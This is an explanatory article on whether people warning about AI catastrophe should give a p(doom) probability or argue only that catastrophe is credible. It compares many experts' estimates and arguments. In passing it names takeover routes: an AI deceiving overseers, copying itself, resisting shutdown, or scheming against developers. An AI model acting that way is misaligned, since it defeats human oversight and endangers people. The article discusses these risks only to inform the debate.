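# Stating a probability of AI catastrophe or arguing only that it is possible: the dispute among advocates

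## What p(doom) means and two ways of warning about AI

People who warn that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity or permanently end human control of the future disagree about how to state the warning. Some give a personal probability of catastrophe, known as p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Others claim only that a catastrophe is possible and credible enough to act on, without estimating how likely it is. A smaller group thinks both approaches distract from the causes of the danger and the policies that might prevent it.

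Both kinds of warning appeared on 8 September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Duncan 2026, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed Coxon and added a probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*).

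### The terms

A p(doom) is one person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) surveys the threats to humanity, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, 2020). The definition covers extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, a dystopia with no way out, and a world in which AI systems hold power and people cannot take it back, even if nobody dies. In Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), Ord dated the catastrophe to the point where humanity loses its potential, which may come before anyone is dead. That would be the last day a deflection mission could have launched in the case of an asteroid,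 and the day people lose control in the case of AI.

The "p" is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly somebody believes something. A person with a p(doom) of 20% thinks a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of five. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that the figure does not mean doom has happened in 20% of some set of past cases. An insurer can count how many houses burned last year and quote a frequency, but nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe. The word "doom" sounds like fate, but the number is only the chance that a catastrophe happens, whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

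Someone who makes a possibility claim says that catastrophe could happen, without saying how likely it is. Such a claim is hard to deny and commits the speaker to very little, since many terrible things could happen. Advocates who talk this way usually mean something stronger, a credible possibility, which they can support with a described mechanism, evidence, or the concern of people who know the technology. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports an example from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer who left Google in 2023 and warned that the technology was becoming more dangerous. In Hinton's example, an AI system mainly tries to achieve whatever goal people give it. It works out smaller goals that would help, and it "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". This could happen without a malicious user. Axios,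 in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), describes other routes: AI helps somebody design a biological weapon, or a system deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists shutdown, or AI starts improving AI faster than humans can follow. A listener learns from each of these accounts what to watch for, but not how likely it is.

### From "could" to 99.99%

Many public warnings say more than that AI "could" cause a catastrophe but don't give a percentage. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which a coalition of AI experts and public figures signed in May 2023, calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This ranks the danger without estimating its probability. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger, ranks it much lower. According to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could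 kill us all*, LeCun regards any guess as a wild one but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, comes closer to saying "it is likely". Axios quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He adds that in that case "most people could die", which presents mass death as a possibility rather than the expected result.

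Advocates also state their probabilities in different forms. In a 2025 CBS interview, Hinton said the chance of AI taking over was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%" (Nolan, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). That range rules out only near-certainty in either direction. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower bound, so someone who believed the probability was 60% could also have written it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10% to 25% (Wright, 2026, *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*). At the high end, Scribner cites an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

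### One shorthand, many questions

These figures are often not comparable, even though they look it. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King writes that a speaker may mean the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks), or shortly after superintelligence. King counts about ten more possible meanings.

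Ord's estimate shows how much the condition matters. *The Precipice* gives a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" in the next hundred years. Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues that the figure has two parts. He put about 50% on humanity creating something more intelligent than itself this century, and 20% on humanity then losing control of its future:

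P(catastrophe) = P(superhuman AI) × P(catastrophe, given superhuman AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The 20% is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing given that another happens. Ord could answer a question about doom with 10% or 20% without changing his beliefs, depending on whether the questioner assumes superhuman AI will arrive.

Assumptions about how people will respond matter as much. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, assuming that humanity starts to take some of the risks seriously. He told the same interviewers that his figure would be about 1 in 3 if the world kept mostly ignoring the risks.

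"Doom" has no fixed definition. In 2023 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Either outcome could reasonably be called "doom". MichaelA could not tell from *The Precipice* whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers only AI systems seizing control, or also a tyrant using obedient systems and a gradual handover of power to machines.

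This gets worse when others repeat the estimates and change the outcome, the period or the person credited. On CBS, Hinton gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems "take over", but Axios gives the same range as his estimate of human extinction. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" but a few lines later writes of AI destroying humanity by 2030, which cuts the period by more than half. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), attributes Hubinger's figure to Coxon, who gave no figure in the post.

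### Where the shorthand came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, the main discussion site of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who try to reason better and like to express their beliefs as probabilities. Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that one reason was attention-seeking. Tyler's example was the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* had mentioned a probability of one half and attracted attention. In that exchange "doom" meant the end of the world from any cause, and only later did it come to refer specifically to AI.

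Some people credit the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist writer who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he disowns it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post whose author had also assumed the term was his, quotes his complaint. He said he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading guesses about when advanced AI would arrive, and just as they seemed to listen, "people invented 'p(doom)' to trade around instead". One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had caused this himself with "Death with Dignity", a 2022 essay that discussed humanity's chances in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds, a scale suited to very small probabilities). Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for changes in the odds and never gave an absolute number. The post's author finds some merit in the commenter's theory but gives more weight to a general culture of putting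 probabilities on things. The dates favour the second explanation, since Tyler's comment predates the essay by some thirteen years.

Effective altruism has much the same culture. Ord helped found the movement, which uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. *The Precipice* brought the practice to general readers. Its table gives a best guess for each threat, from one in a billion for a stellar explosion to 1 in 10 for AI. Ord warned that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means anything from roughly 3% to 30%. The total of 1 in 6 was repeated without that warning. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, notes that it made headlines and had recently appeared in a speech by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh.

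The shorthand p(doom) reached the press in 2023, when newspapers and business magazines began explaining it to their readers. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and Hinton left Google soon after. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he first spoke that year of a roughly 10% chance of catastrophic consequences. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream".

### Recent statements

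The table sets out what some prominent people said in 2025 and 2026, with the event and the period kept apart from the number.

| Speaker and date | Event | Period | Likelihood | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton on CBS, 2025 | AI systems take over | None given | 10% to 20%, a "wild guess" | Nolan |
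| Jacob Coxon, 8 September 2026 | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | No number: "could" | Duncan |
| Evan Hubinger, 8 September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% | Shendruk |
| Geoffrey Hinton on the BBC, 9 September 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | None tied to the figure; he thinks it could come within ten years | 10% is "not unreasonable" | Harford; 凤凰网 |
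| Paul Christiano, September 2026 | Permanent loss of control over superintelligence | None; applies if people build it without more robust alignment | No number: "I expect" | Axios |
| Yann LeCun, reported September 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None given | No number: far less likely than nuclear holocaust | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton in the *Guardian*, October 2026 | Human extinction | The coming decades | 10% to 20% | 凤凰网 |

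Hinton's three entries all fall within 10% to 20%, although the events they describe range from takeover to extinction. If he meant every figure exactly, he would have to think extinction about as likely as takeover, even though a takeover might well leave people alive. It is more natural to read the number as a rough indication of how serious he thinks the risk is, and he gives little reason to read it otherwise. He told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. He still thinks some guesses are worse than others. According to 凤凰网, he said on the BBC that it would be silly to put the risk at only 1%.

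Others who work on the problem decline to give a number. When an interviewer asked the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda for his p(doom), he refused, saying that he was not particularly confident in his answer and that the custom of asking people for a figure on the spot makes such figures look more important than they are. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes his reply.

### What a speaker may want from a statement

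Harford observes that people make forecasts for many reasons, including small talk, attention and reputation, and only sometimes to help someone make a decision. AI safety advocates also have various purposes, and wording that works for one can be unsuitable for another.

Ord gave his estimates mainly to inform readers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on these dangers and call them only serious or severe. Even a one-in-a-million risk can be worth taking seriously, so readers would want to know whether he meant a risk that small or a much larger one. He did not expect what he wrote about each risk to compel readers to accept his figure.

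Hinton's use is closer to persuasion. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in the *Guardian* interview, as relayed by 凤凰网, that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening, and said that nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of overturning. Used this way, a percentage is close to an emphatic claim that catastrophe is possible, and it matters little whether the figure is 10% or 20%.

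A third purpose is to justify a policy or a use of effort. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or 0.1% of a world population of just over eight billion. This figure depends on how much the work lowers the risk and only loosely on the initial risk, so someone with no settled p(doom) could make the same argument. They would still need to believe that the risk is at least 0.1% and that the work would help.

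Lastly, a speaker may want to be held to account for a forecast, or a listener may want to hold them to it. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that many expert forecasters are too vague to check. His remedy, as Harford describes it, is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Hubinger's statement meets the first two requirements better than most. But humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute it, since a chance of catastrophe somewhat above 10% leaves survival the likelier outcome, and if humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to check. Coxon's "could" is equally hard to refute. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of smaller disasters caused by AI, such as the loss of a thousand lives, that people could verify afterwards.

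## The case for stating a probability

People who defend giving a p(doom) mostly accept that nobody can calculate one. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton agreed to a figure of 20% within 20 years and then called all such numbers "just gut feelings". The defenders think a gut feeling is still more useful to a listener when expressed as a percentage than as "a serious risk".

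Three writers make most of the case. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2024), defends assigning probabilities to events that happen only once. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, responded to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. *In partial defence of p(doom)* is by an advocate who dislikes much about the term but thinks the question is worth asking.

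### "Very unlikely" and 5%

Alexander imagines a team of experts who have studied whether people can reach Mars by 2050. They have no mathematical model but have found faults in every planned rocket, and their leader reports that a landing is "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto by 2050 is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. The leader could invent more grades of "unlikely" and teach everyone what each one means, or could just say 5%. A space agency might act differently at 5% than at 25%, but "unlikely" covers both.

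Hickman adds that people who object to the numbers also make forecasts, but in words. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a risk as "negligible". They also think restricting AI development would increase the danger, and Hickman asks "by how much?" Readers interpret such words differently. Hickman cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers said what percentage they took various everyday phrases to mean.

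Within about a week in November 2026, Christiano described the risk of an AI takeover both with and without a number. In a Toronto lecture, he called it a high risk within three years. He then told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Someone who heard only the lecture could have thought he meant 5% or 60%.

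A percentage gives only the likelihood of an event, though, and the speaker still has to describe the event. Hinton often compares AI to a tiger cub that will grow up. When he accepted the 20% figure, the conversation turned to whether the tiger would eat everyone in the room or 20% of them, and he had to confirm that he meant a 20% chance that it would eat everyone. Press coverage made Hubinger's estimate similarly unclear. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* attaches the 10% to "could kill", which, read literally, gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. That is a weaker claim than that it will.

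### Ruling out one in a billion

"AI could kill everyone" is true even if the chance is one in a billion, which is roughly the chance Ord gives for an existential catastrophe from a stellar explosion. Stating a probability makes clear that the speaker means a much higher risk than that. Hinton gives a number for this reason, while admitting that nobody knows how serious the risk is, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

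Even a rough estimate of p(doom), the probability of AI catastrophe, is enough to identify large disagreements. A commenter under *In partial defence of p(doom)* thinks it is worth quickly asking people for their estimate because answers below 1%, around 20% and above 90% are so different. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark put p(doom) above 90% and Ball put it below 0.1%. That gap would probably lead them to disagree about policy even if they agreed about everything else.

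Christiano's wording suits the purpose well because it gives only an order of magnitude. The headline of Constantin's article changes it to "about 10%", which sounds more exact than what Christiano said.

### Probabilities for events that happen once

Some critics call a p(doom) a meaningless, made-up number because it isn't based on a past frequency. Alexander replies that good forecasters' probabilities are useful even for events that can happen only once. Samotsvety, a team of highly rated forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a president faces impeachment, and the things to which it gives 17% happen about 17% of the time. The team revises its estimates sensibly as news comes in, and an oil trader who relied on them would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. If somebody still insists that such an estimate isn't a real probability, Alexander offers to call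 it a "shmrobability". His shmrobability that AI destroys all humans before 2100 is 20%, and he asks readers to treat it exactly as they would a probability.

He also does not accept that a percentage implies much knowledge. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which side it favours. The figure describes how likely each outcome is, and a listener who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask.

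This defence is hardest to apply to AI, as Alexander knows. He argues that a person with no knowledge should say 50%, so anyone who finds 50% absurd must know something relevant, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But 50% comes from dividing the future into two outcomes. If the outcomes are extinction, survival under AI rule and continued human control, the same person should give extinction a probability of one third. The podcast episode *69 contra scott alexander on probability* disputes all five of the essay's arguments, including the one about 50%.

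Forecasting teams earn their track record on questions that can be settled, usually fairly soon. Their success is good evidence that one-off events can have useful probabilities, but much weaker evidence that anyone can forecast human extinction, where critics say the numbers have no basis. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars or impeachment, but he still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

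### Comparison and consistency

Hickman argues that governments and donors need numbers to divide their effort between dangers. People can agree on which past asteroid impacts to count, and new information changes the estimated risk little, but AI has no agreed reference class. Even so, Hickman thinks a solid case for a very small risk is less useful for decisions than a large body of speculative cases for a bigger one. Comparing the two risks requires some estimate of both.

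Numbers also let a listener check whether a speaker's beliefs fit together, a benefit that one commenter stresses under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*. Christiano's interview gives an example. As well as his rough 10% for a takeover in the next year, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down, Constantin reports. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, the two figures imply a conditional probability:

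P(takeover, given superintelligence) ≈ 0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.3

Yet he wrote "I expect" in his September warning about superintelligence without more robust alignment, which suggests a probability above 50%. He may have a good explanation, such as that the loss of control could take longer than a year, or that developers have some chance of improving alignment first. With the numbers, an interviewer at least knows what to ask him.

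Hickman's own illustration fails a check of this kind. She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Then AI helps somebody carry out a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The worried person had thought such an attack 80% likely and moves only to 10.2%. The sceptic had thought it 1% likely and moves to one in a thousand. The example shows nicely how a surprise moves the person who did not expect it, but the sceptic's numbers can't all be right. The original estimate has to include the futures in which the attack happens:

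P(catastrophe) ≥ P(attack) × P(catastrophe, given attack) = 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. A consistent sceptic could move to one in 10,000 at most. If the two people had said "very unlikely" and "more worried now", nobody could have caught the mistake.

### Being open to correction

In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. Digital Watch reports that in the 2025 interview he admitted to being wrong by about a factor of three. He could measure his error because the prediction had a date. In September 2026 Huang complained that "all of his predictions have been wrong" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). That is unfair as a summary of Hinton's career, but Huang would have found it much harder to attack a forecaster who had only said what could happen.

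Hickman's best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 11 December 2021, Metaculus opened a question about whether Russia would invade before 2023. Four days later, with about a hundred people forecasting, the community's estimate was 34%. It was 45% on 28 January, the day President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". On 9 February Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", and two days later the estimate jumped to 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. One question picked after the event is weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts usually are, but readers could follow the estimate from week to week, which they could not do with the headlines.

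Hickman makes the same point about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that a tournament on existential risk might produce different numbers if the organisers ran it again. She thinks that is appropriate, since forecasters should change their estimates as evidence comes in. Christiano, for example, put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20% in 2023, and by November 2026 he put it at roughly 10% for the following year alone.

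Only the short-term forecasts can turn out wrong in time to matter. Hickman therefore suggests keeping track of who does well on them. She argues that if the pace of AI progress keeps surprising someone, people should be slower to trust that person's assurance that AI is all hype. This is reasonable but indirect, because someone could predict next year's models very well and still be wrong about whether AI will try to take over.

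### Saying what one believes

Nanda declined to give an estimate because he was not confident in his answer. Other people have an estimate but keep it to themselves, which may mislead their listeners. According to 凤凰网, Coxon wrote on resigning that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the public is getting a false impression, even though each statement may be true. For example, a researcher who privately thinks the chance of catastrophe is 60% can truthfully say that "the risk deserves attention", and most listeners will guess a far lower number.

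One commenter under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* thinks it would be "crazy" to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. The post's author gives a milder reason to ask people for an estimate, which is that they probably have an implicit belief already.

A speaker can also be candid without giving a percentage. Saying "I think AI will more likely than not kill us" does not understate the risk. Nanda did not mislead anybody by declining to give a percentage, since he explained why. The argument counts against using words instead of a number only when speakers use them to understate the risk.

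### An expert's number as a reason to look

Alexander defends answering an argument by citing the 20% estimate of Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. He compares this to mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming. He thinks people who object misunderstand the purpose of citing the figure, which is to let listeners know that an expert has found certain arguments convincing and that those arguments are worth reading.

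*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that stating a probability is useful with people who have never heard the case for worrying about AI. Its author tells them that a founder of the field regrets his life's work and thinks it is more than 50% likely to kill everyone. That figure is well above the 10% to 20% Hinton gives in interviews, though either would make most people ask why. The author uses the number only to turn the conversation to the reasons.

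The author also puts the question to people who work at AI companies. If someone answers 80%, the conversation turns to what a person in that job should do. If the answer is below 1%, the author suspects that the person doesn't know the arguments or is "maybe dumb in some ways". That inference is too quick, because LeCun knows the field as well as almost anyone and thinks doom very unlikely. If Hinton's high estimate is a reason to read his work, the same reasoning applies to LeCun and his low estimate.

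The author puts p(doom) at about 80%, but warns of being badly calibrated on such things. The explanation for the other 20% is more informative than the 80% figure. Most of that 20% comes from the possibility that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely.

### Ranges, conditions and wild guesses

Few speakers give a probability without qualifying it. Hinton qualified his 10% to 20% by calling it a "wild guess" and by giving much wider bounds of 1% and 99%. He was far more confident of the bounds, adding that "pretty much all the experts can agree on that", as Nolan reports.

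*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends that most people give ranges, because nobody should state a more precise figure than they can back up. It says a range is still better than "probably not" because everyone shares the units. It also recommends separating the chance of doom if people build superintelligence soon with present techniques from the chance all things considered. One commenter objects that developers will be using different techniques by then. The conditional figure could be far higher than the speaker's overall estimate, and others will quote it as a forecast. Christiano reduced that danger by giving both figures, roughly 10% overall and "significantly more than" that if developers race ahead without precautions.

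These hedges do not weaken the argument about one in a billion, because even Hinton's lower bound of 1% is ten million times as high. They also make an estimate more candid, since an unsure speaker who admits it gives a truer account than one who only says 15%.

Rough estimates can still rank risks whose probabilities are far apart. Ord's range for AI, roughly 3% to 30%, is far above his estimate for a stellar explosion. He gave engineered pandemics 1 in 30, or about 1% to 10% with the same allowance for error. That range overlaps with the one for AI, so his ranking of the two is much less secure.

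The claim that a number has one meaning is weaker. Hinton's "10% to 20%" has fixed ends, but "wild guess" is itself a vague phrase, and it leaves open whether he would be surprised to learn that 3% or 50% was more accurate. The claim that a number is open to correction is weakest. No evidence short of near-proof could count against an estimate of 1% to 99%, and Hinton denies that he is making a prediction. An expert's hedged number can still lead people to the arguments, though it is a poor number to adopt without reading them.

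### Numbers for choosing what to work on

Some commenters under *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* use probabilities in their own safety work. One thinks anybody trying to prevent an AI takeover should have a model that yields a rough probability of takeover. This commenter constantly considers how the risk changes if an AI system schemes, meaning it secretly works against its developers, or if a responsible company has a three-year lead. Another uses such estimates to decide whether to work on "Plan A" worlds, where people are more willing to act on the danger, or "Plan D" worlds, where they are less willing.

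An invented example shows how the choice works. Suppose a researcher thinks a careless world 70% likely and a careful one 30% likely, with takeover risks of 60% and 20%. One project would cut the risk in the careless world to 50%, and another would cut it in the careful world to 5%:

Careless-world project: 0.7 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.07

Careful-world project: 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.045

The first project is better by this calculation, although the second makes a bigger difference in the scenario it is meant for. The researcher's overall probability of takeover, 48%, plays no part in the choice. This fits the second commenter's remark that the probability of takeover follows from the variables that matter for decisions, and that estimates of when powerful AI will arrive are more useful. Researchers who work this way don't need to publish a p(doom), but they can usually give one if asked.

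## The case for claiming only that catastrophe is credible

Advocates who argue only that AI catastrophe could really happen, and that nobody has shown it won't, ask their listeners to accept less than those who state a probability. A listener can agree without deciding when superintelligence will arrive or how hard it will be to control. This weaker claim may be all someone needs to decide whether the risk deserves any attention, although a researcher choosing between two safety projects needs at least rough probabilities.

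Leaving out the number also has practical advantages. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign the same statement as someone who puts it at 60%. Huang could complain that Hinton's number rested on no science, but "nobody knows how to control this" contains no number to attack. Giving no estimate also keeps advocates from inflating one. A commenter under *X-Risk Agnosticism*, an essay by the philosopher Richard Y. Chappell, observes that people tend either to exaggerate small probabilities or to ignore them, which gives advocates a reason to push their guesses slightly higher.

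The most ambitious claim for this approach is that it moves the burden of proof to people who see no danger. Chappell sets out the reasoning step by step.

### Chappell's argument

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) addresses people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. When other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually can't tell whether they think the risk is negligible or think it is fine to ignore a non-negligible risk. He finds both views unreasonable and asks anyone who rejects his conclusion to name the premise they reject.

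He begins by claiming that humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later, because nothing rules it out in principle and he sees no reason to assume that politics will stop it by default. He adds that nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years.

The commenter fergusq, an AI researcher, rejects this premise and thinks any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence. In fergusq's view, current language models don't change that because they cannot work out which abilities they lack and then learn them efficiently. Ada Lovelace's contemporaries were excited about Babbage's Analytical Engine in the 1840s, but the first general-purpose digital computer took another hundred years. Chappell replies that Lovelace could have been 99% confident of a hurdle and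 still allowed 1% for rapid progress. He suggests imagining a list, made at the end of history, of the hundred greatest periods of breakthrough in computing before superintelligence, and thinks it would be incredible to leave the present off it. If each period on the list were equally likely to be the last, the present would get 1%. By November 2026 Christiano was giving about one chance in three for a single year, far above Chappell's minimum.

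The next premise is that the stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive superintelligence. Chappell also considers gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control of their affairs bit by bit, highly credible even if AI improves only slowly.

The last premise is that society should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction, which warrant urgent research and precautions. A 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to count as such a risk. The conclusion is that AI risk warrants both, though Chappell leaves open what form the precautions should take.

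The argument never mentions a p(doom), but likelihoods enter it in several places. The 1% is the obvious one. "Credible" is another, since Chappell explains in the comments that by a credible chance he means one above 1%. "Can't be confident" also hides a number. Suppose that being confident of survival means thinking it at least 95% likely. Then someone who just falls short of confidence, and who accepts only Chappell's minimum for the technology, is committed to this:

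P(catastrophe) ≈ P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, given superintelligence) = 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

That is one in 2,000, far below the 1% that readers may take away from the argument. The low figure is a strength, because someone with a very low p(doom) can accept every step. But the argument still requires some minimum probability. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million, which is 5,000 times lower. Grilo supports some research and precautions but doesn't think more are urgent. Calling the risk "credible" doesn't resolve the disagreement between Grilo and Chappell about its probability.

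Another objection, from fergusq, is that AI safety is a poor cause to fund even if the 1% is granted, because plenty of people already work on it and nobody can do useful research on a technology that doesn't exist. A third commenter, David Mathers, answers that whether effective altruists should spend their money on AI safety is a separate question from whether society should spend something on it. That seems right. Chappell's argument justifies giving attention to AI risk, but not ranking it above other causes.

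### Giving weight to gloomy views

In the earlier *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell explains why someone with no settled view should still take existential risk seriously. One could estimate the risk from the fact that humanity has never wiped itself out, or from the absence of visible alien civilisations, which might mean that something usually destroys intelligent species. One could also defer to specialists or judge the arguments directly. Chappell doesn't know which method is best, so he gives some weight to each.

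An invented example shows what follows. Suppose a person is 90% sure of a cheerful method that puts the risk at one in 10,000, and gives the other 10% to a gloomy method that puts it at one in ten:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.01

Nearly all of the resulting 1% comes from the method that this person thinks is probably wrong. The conclusion is therefore hard to overturn, because an objection that halves the weight of the gloomy method only halves the answer. But the answer also depends almost entirely on that weight, and being agnostic doesn't determine what the weight should be. A person could reach an alarming answer about nearly anything by giving 10% weight to someone else's alarming view.

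Chappell considers any estimate from about 0.1% to 5% reasonable for the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind this century, and leans towards 1%. He admits that these are "basically made-up numbers", but argues that spending nothing on prevention would be justified only for someone who could rule out disaster with extreme confidence, perhaps to one in a million. He compares the situation to living near a nuclear power station, where residents want safety engineers even if they trust that a catastrophic failure in their lifetimes is less than 0.1% likely.

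### The safe uncertainty fallacy

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander criticizes the argument that nobody can predict how AI will turn out and "therefore, it'll be fine". He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written on the blog Marginal Revolution that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that existential risk from AI is "a distant possibility, just like every other future". Cowen concluded that society should go ahead with developing AI.

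Alexander suggests that Cowen may mean something more defensible, that things rarely kill humanity, so the risk is low until someone proves otherwise. In response, he asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody has a record of past starships, but that would be a strange reason to relax. People can also choose almost any set of past events to compare with AI. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human-like species has succeeded an earlier one and wiped it out about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%.

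Alexander argues that extinction doesn't have a 1% chance just because it is one of a hundred possible futures, since those futures are not equally likely. In the starship case, the aliens might be traders, scientists, missionaries or long dead, but listing more possibilities doesn't make the ship any safer. He also rejects the rule that an unproven danger has zero probability. He recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study.

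These arguments count against concluding from "nobody knows" that "it will be fine", but they don't support concluding that "it will probably be terrible" either, and Alexander doesn't do so. He reached his own estimate at the time, 33%, by thinking about AI in particular, and he wants Cowen to do the same. "Distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5% or 1%, and Alexander suspects the phrase appeals to people because it lets them admit some risk while telling others not to worry. Advocates who say "credible possibility" are open to the same complaint, because the phrase sounds alarming but doesn't commit them to a number.

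### Hassabis and Bengio

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, starts from the same ignorance as Cowen but reaches a different conclusion. When the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork* asked for his p(doom) in 2024, he replied that the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun indicates that nobody knows, and that "it is nonsense to put a probability on it", according to *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. He did know that the risk is "non-zero", and he wanted people to research it carefully well before human-level AI arrives. Google DeepMind's chief AI officer likewise said in August 2026 that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "not zero", according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

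Hassabis presumably meant more than that the risk is above zero, which is also true of the risk from a stellar explosion. The year before, he had signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

Yoshua Bengio has sometimes acted more like Hinton than Hassabis by giving a number and explaining how he got it. He did so in an interview quoted on *P(Doom)*, a web page about what figure he will give next. He put 50% on AI reaching human-level abilities within a decade and more than 50% on AI, or people using it, then turning against humanity on a large scale. He thought the chance of holding off such an attack was "maybe 50 per cent". Multiplied together, these give at least 12.5%. People usually cite him as saying 20%, which would require the second figure to be 80%.

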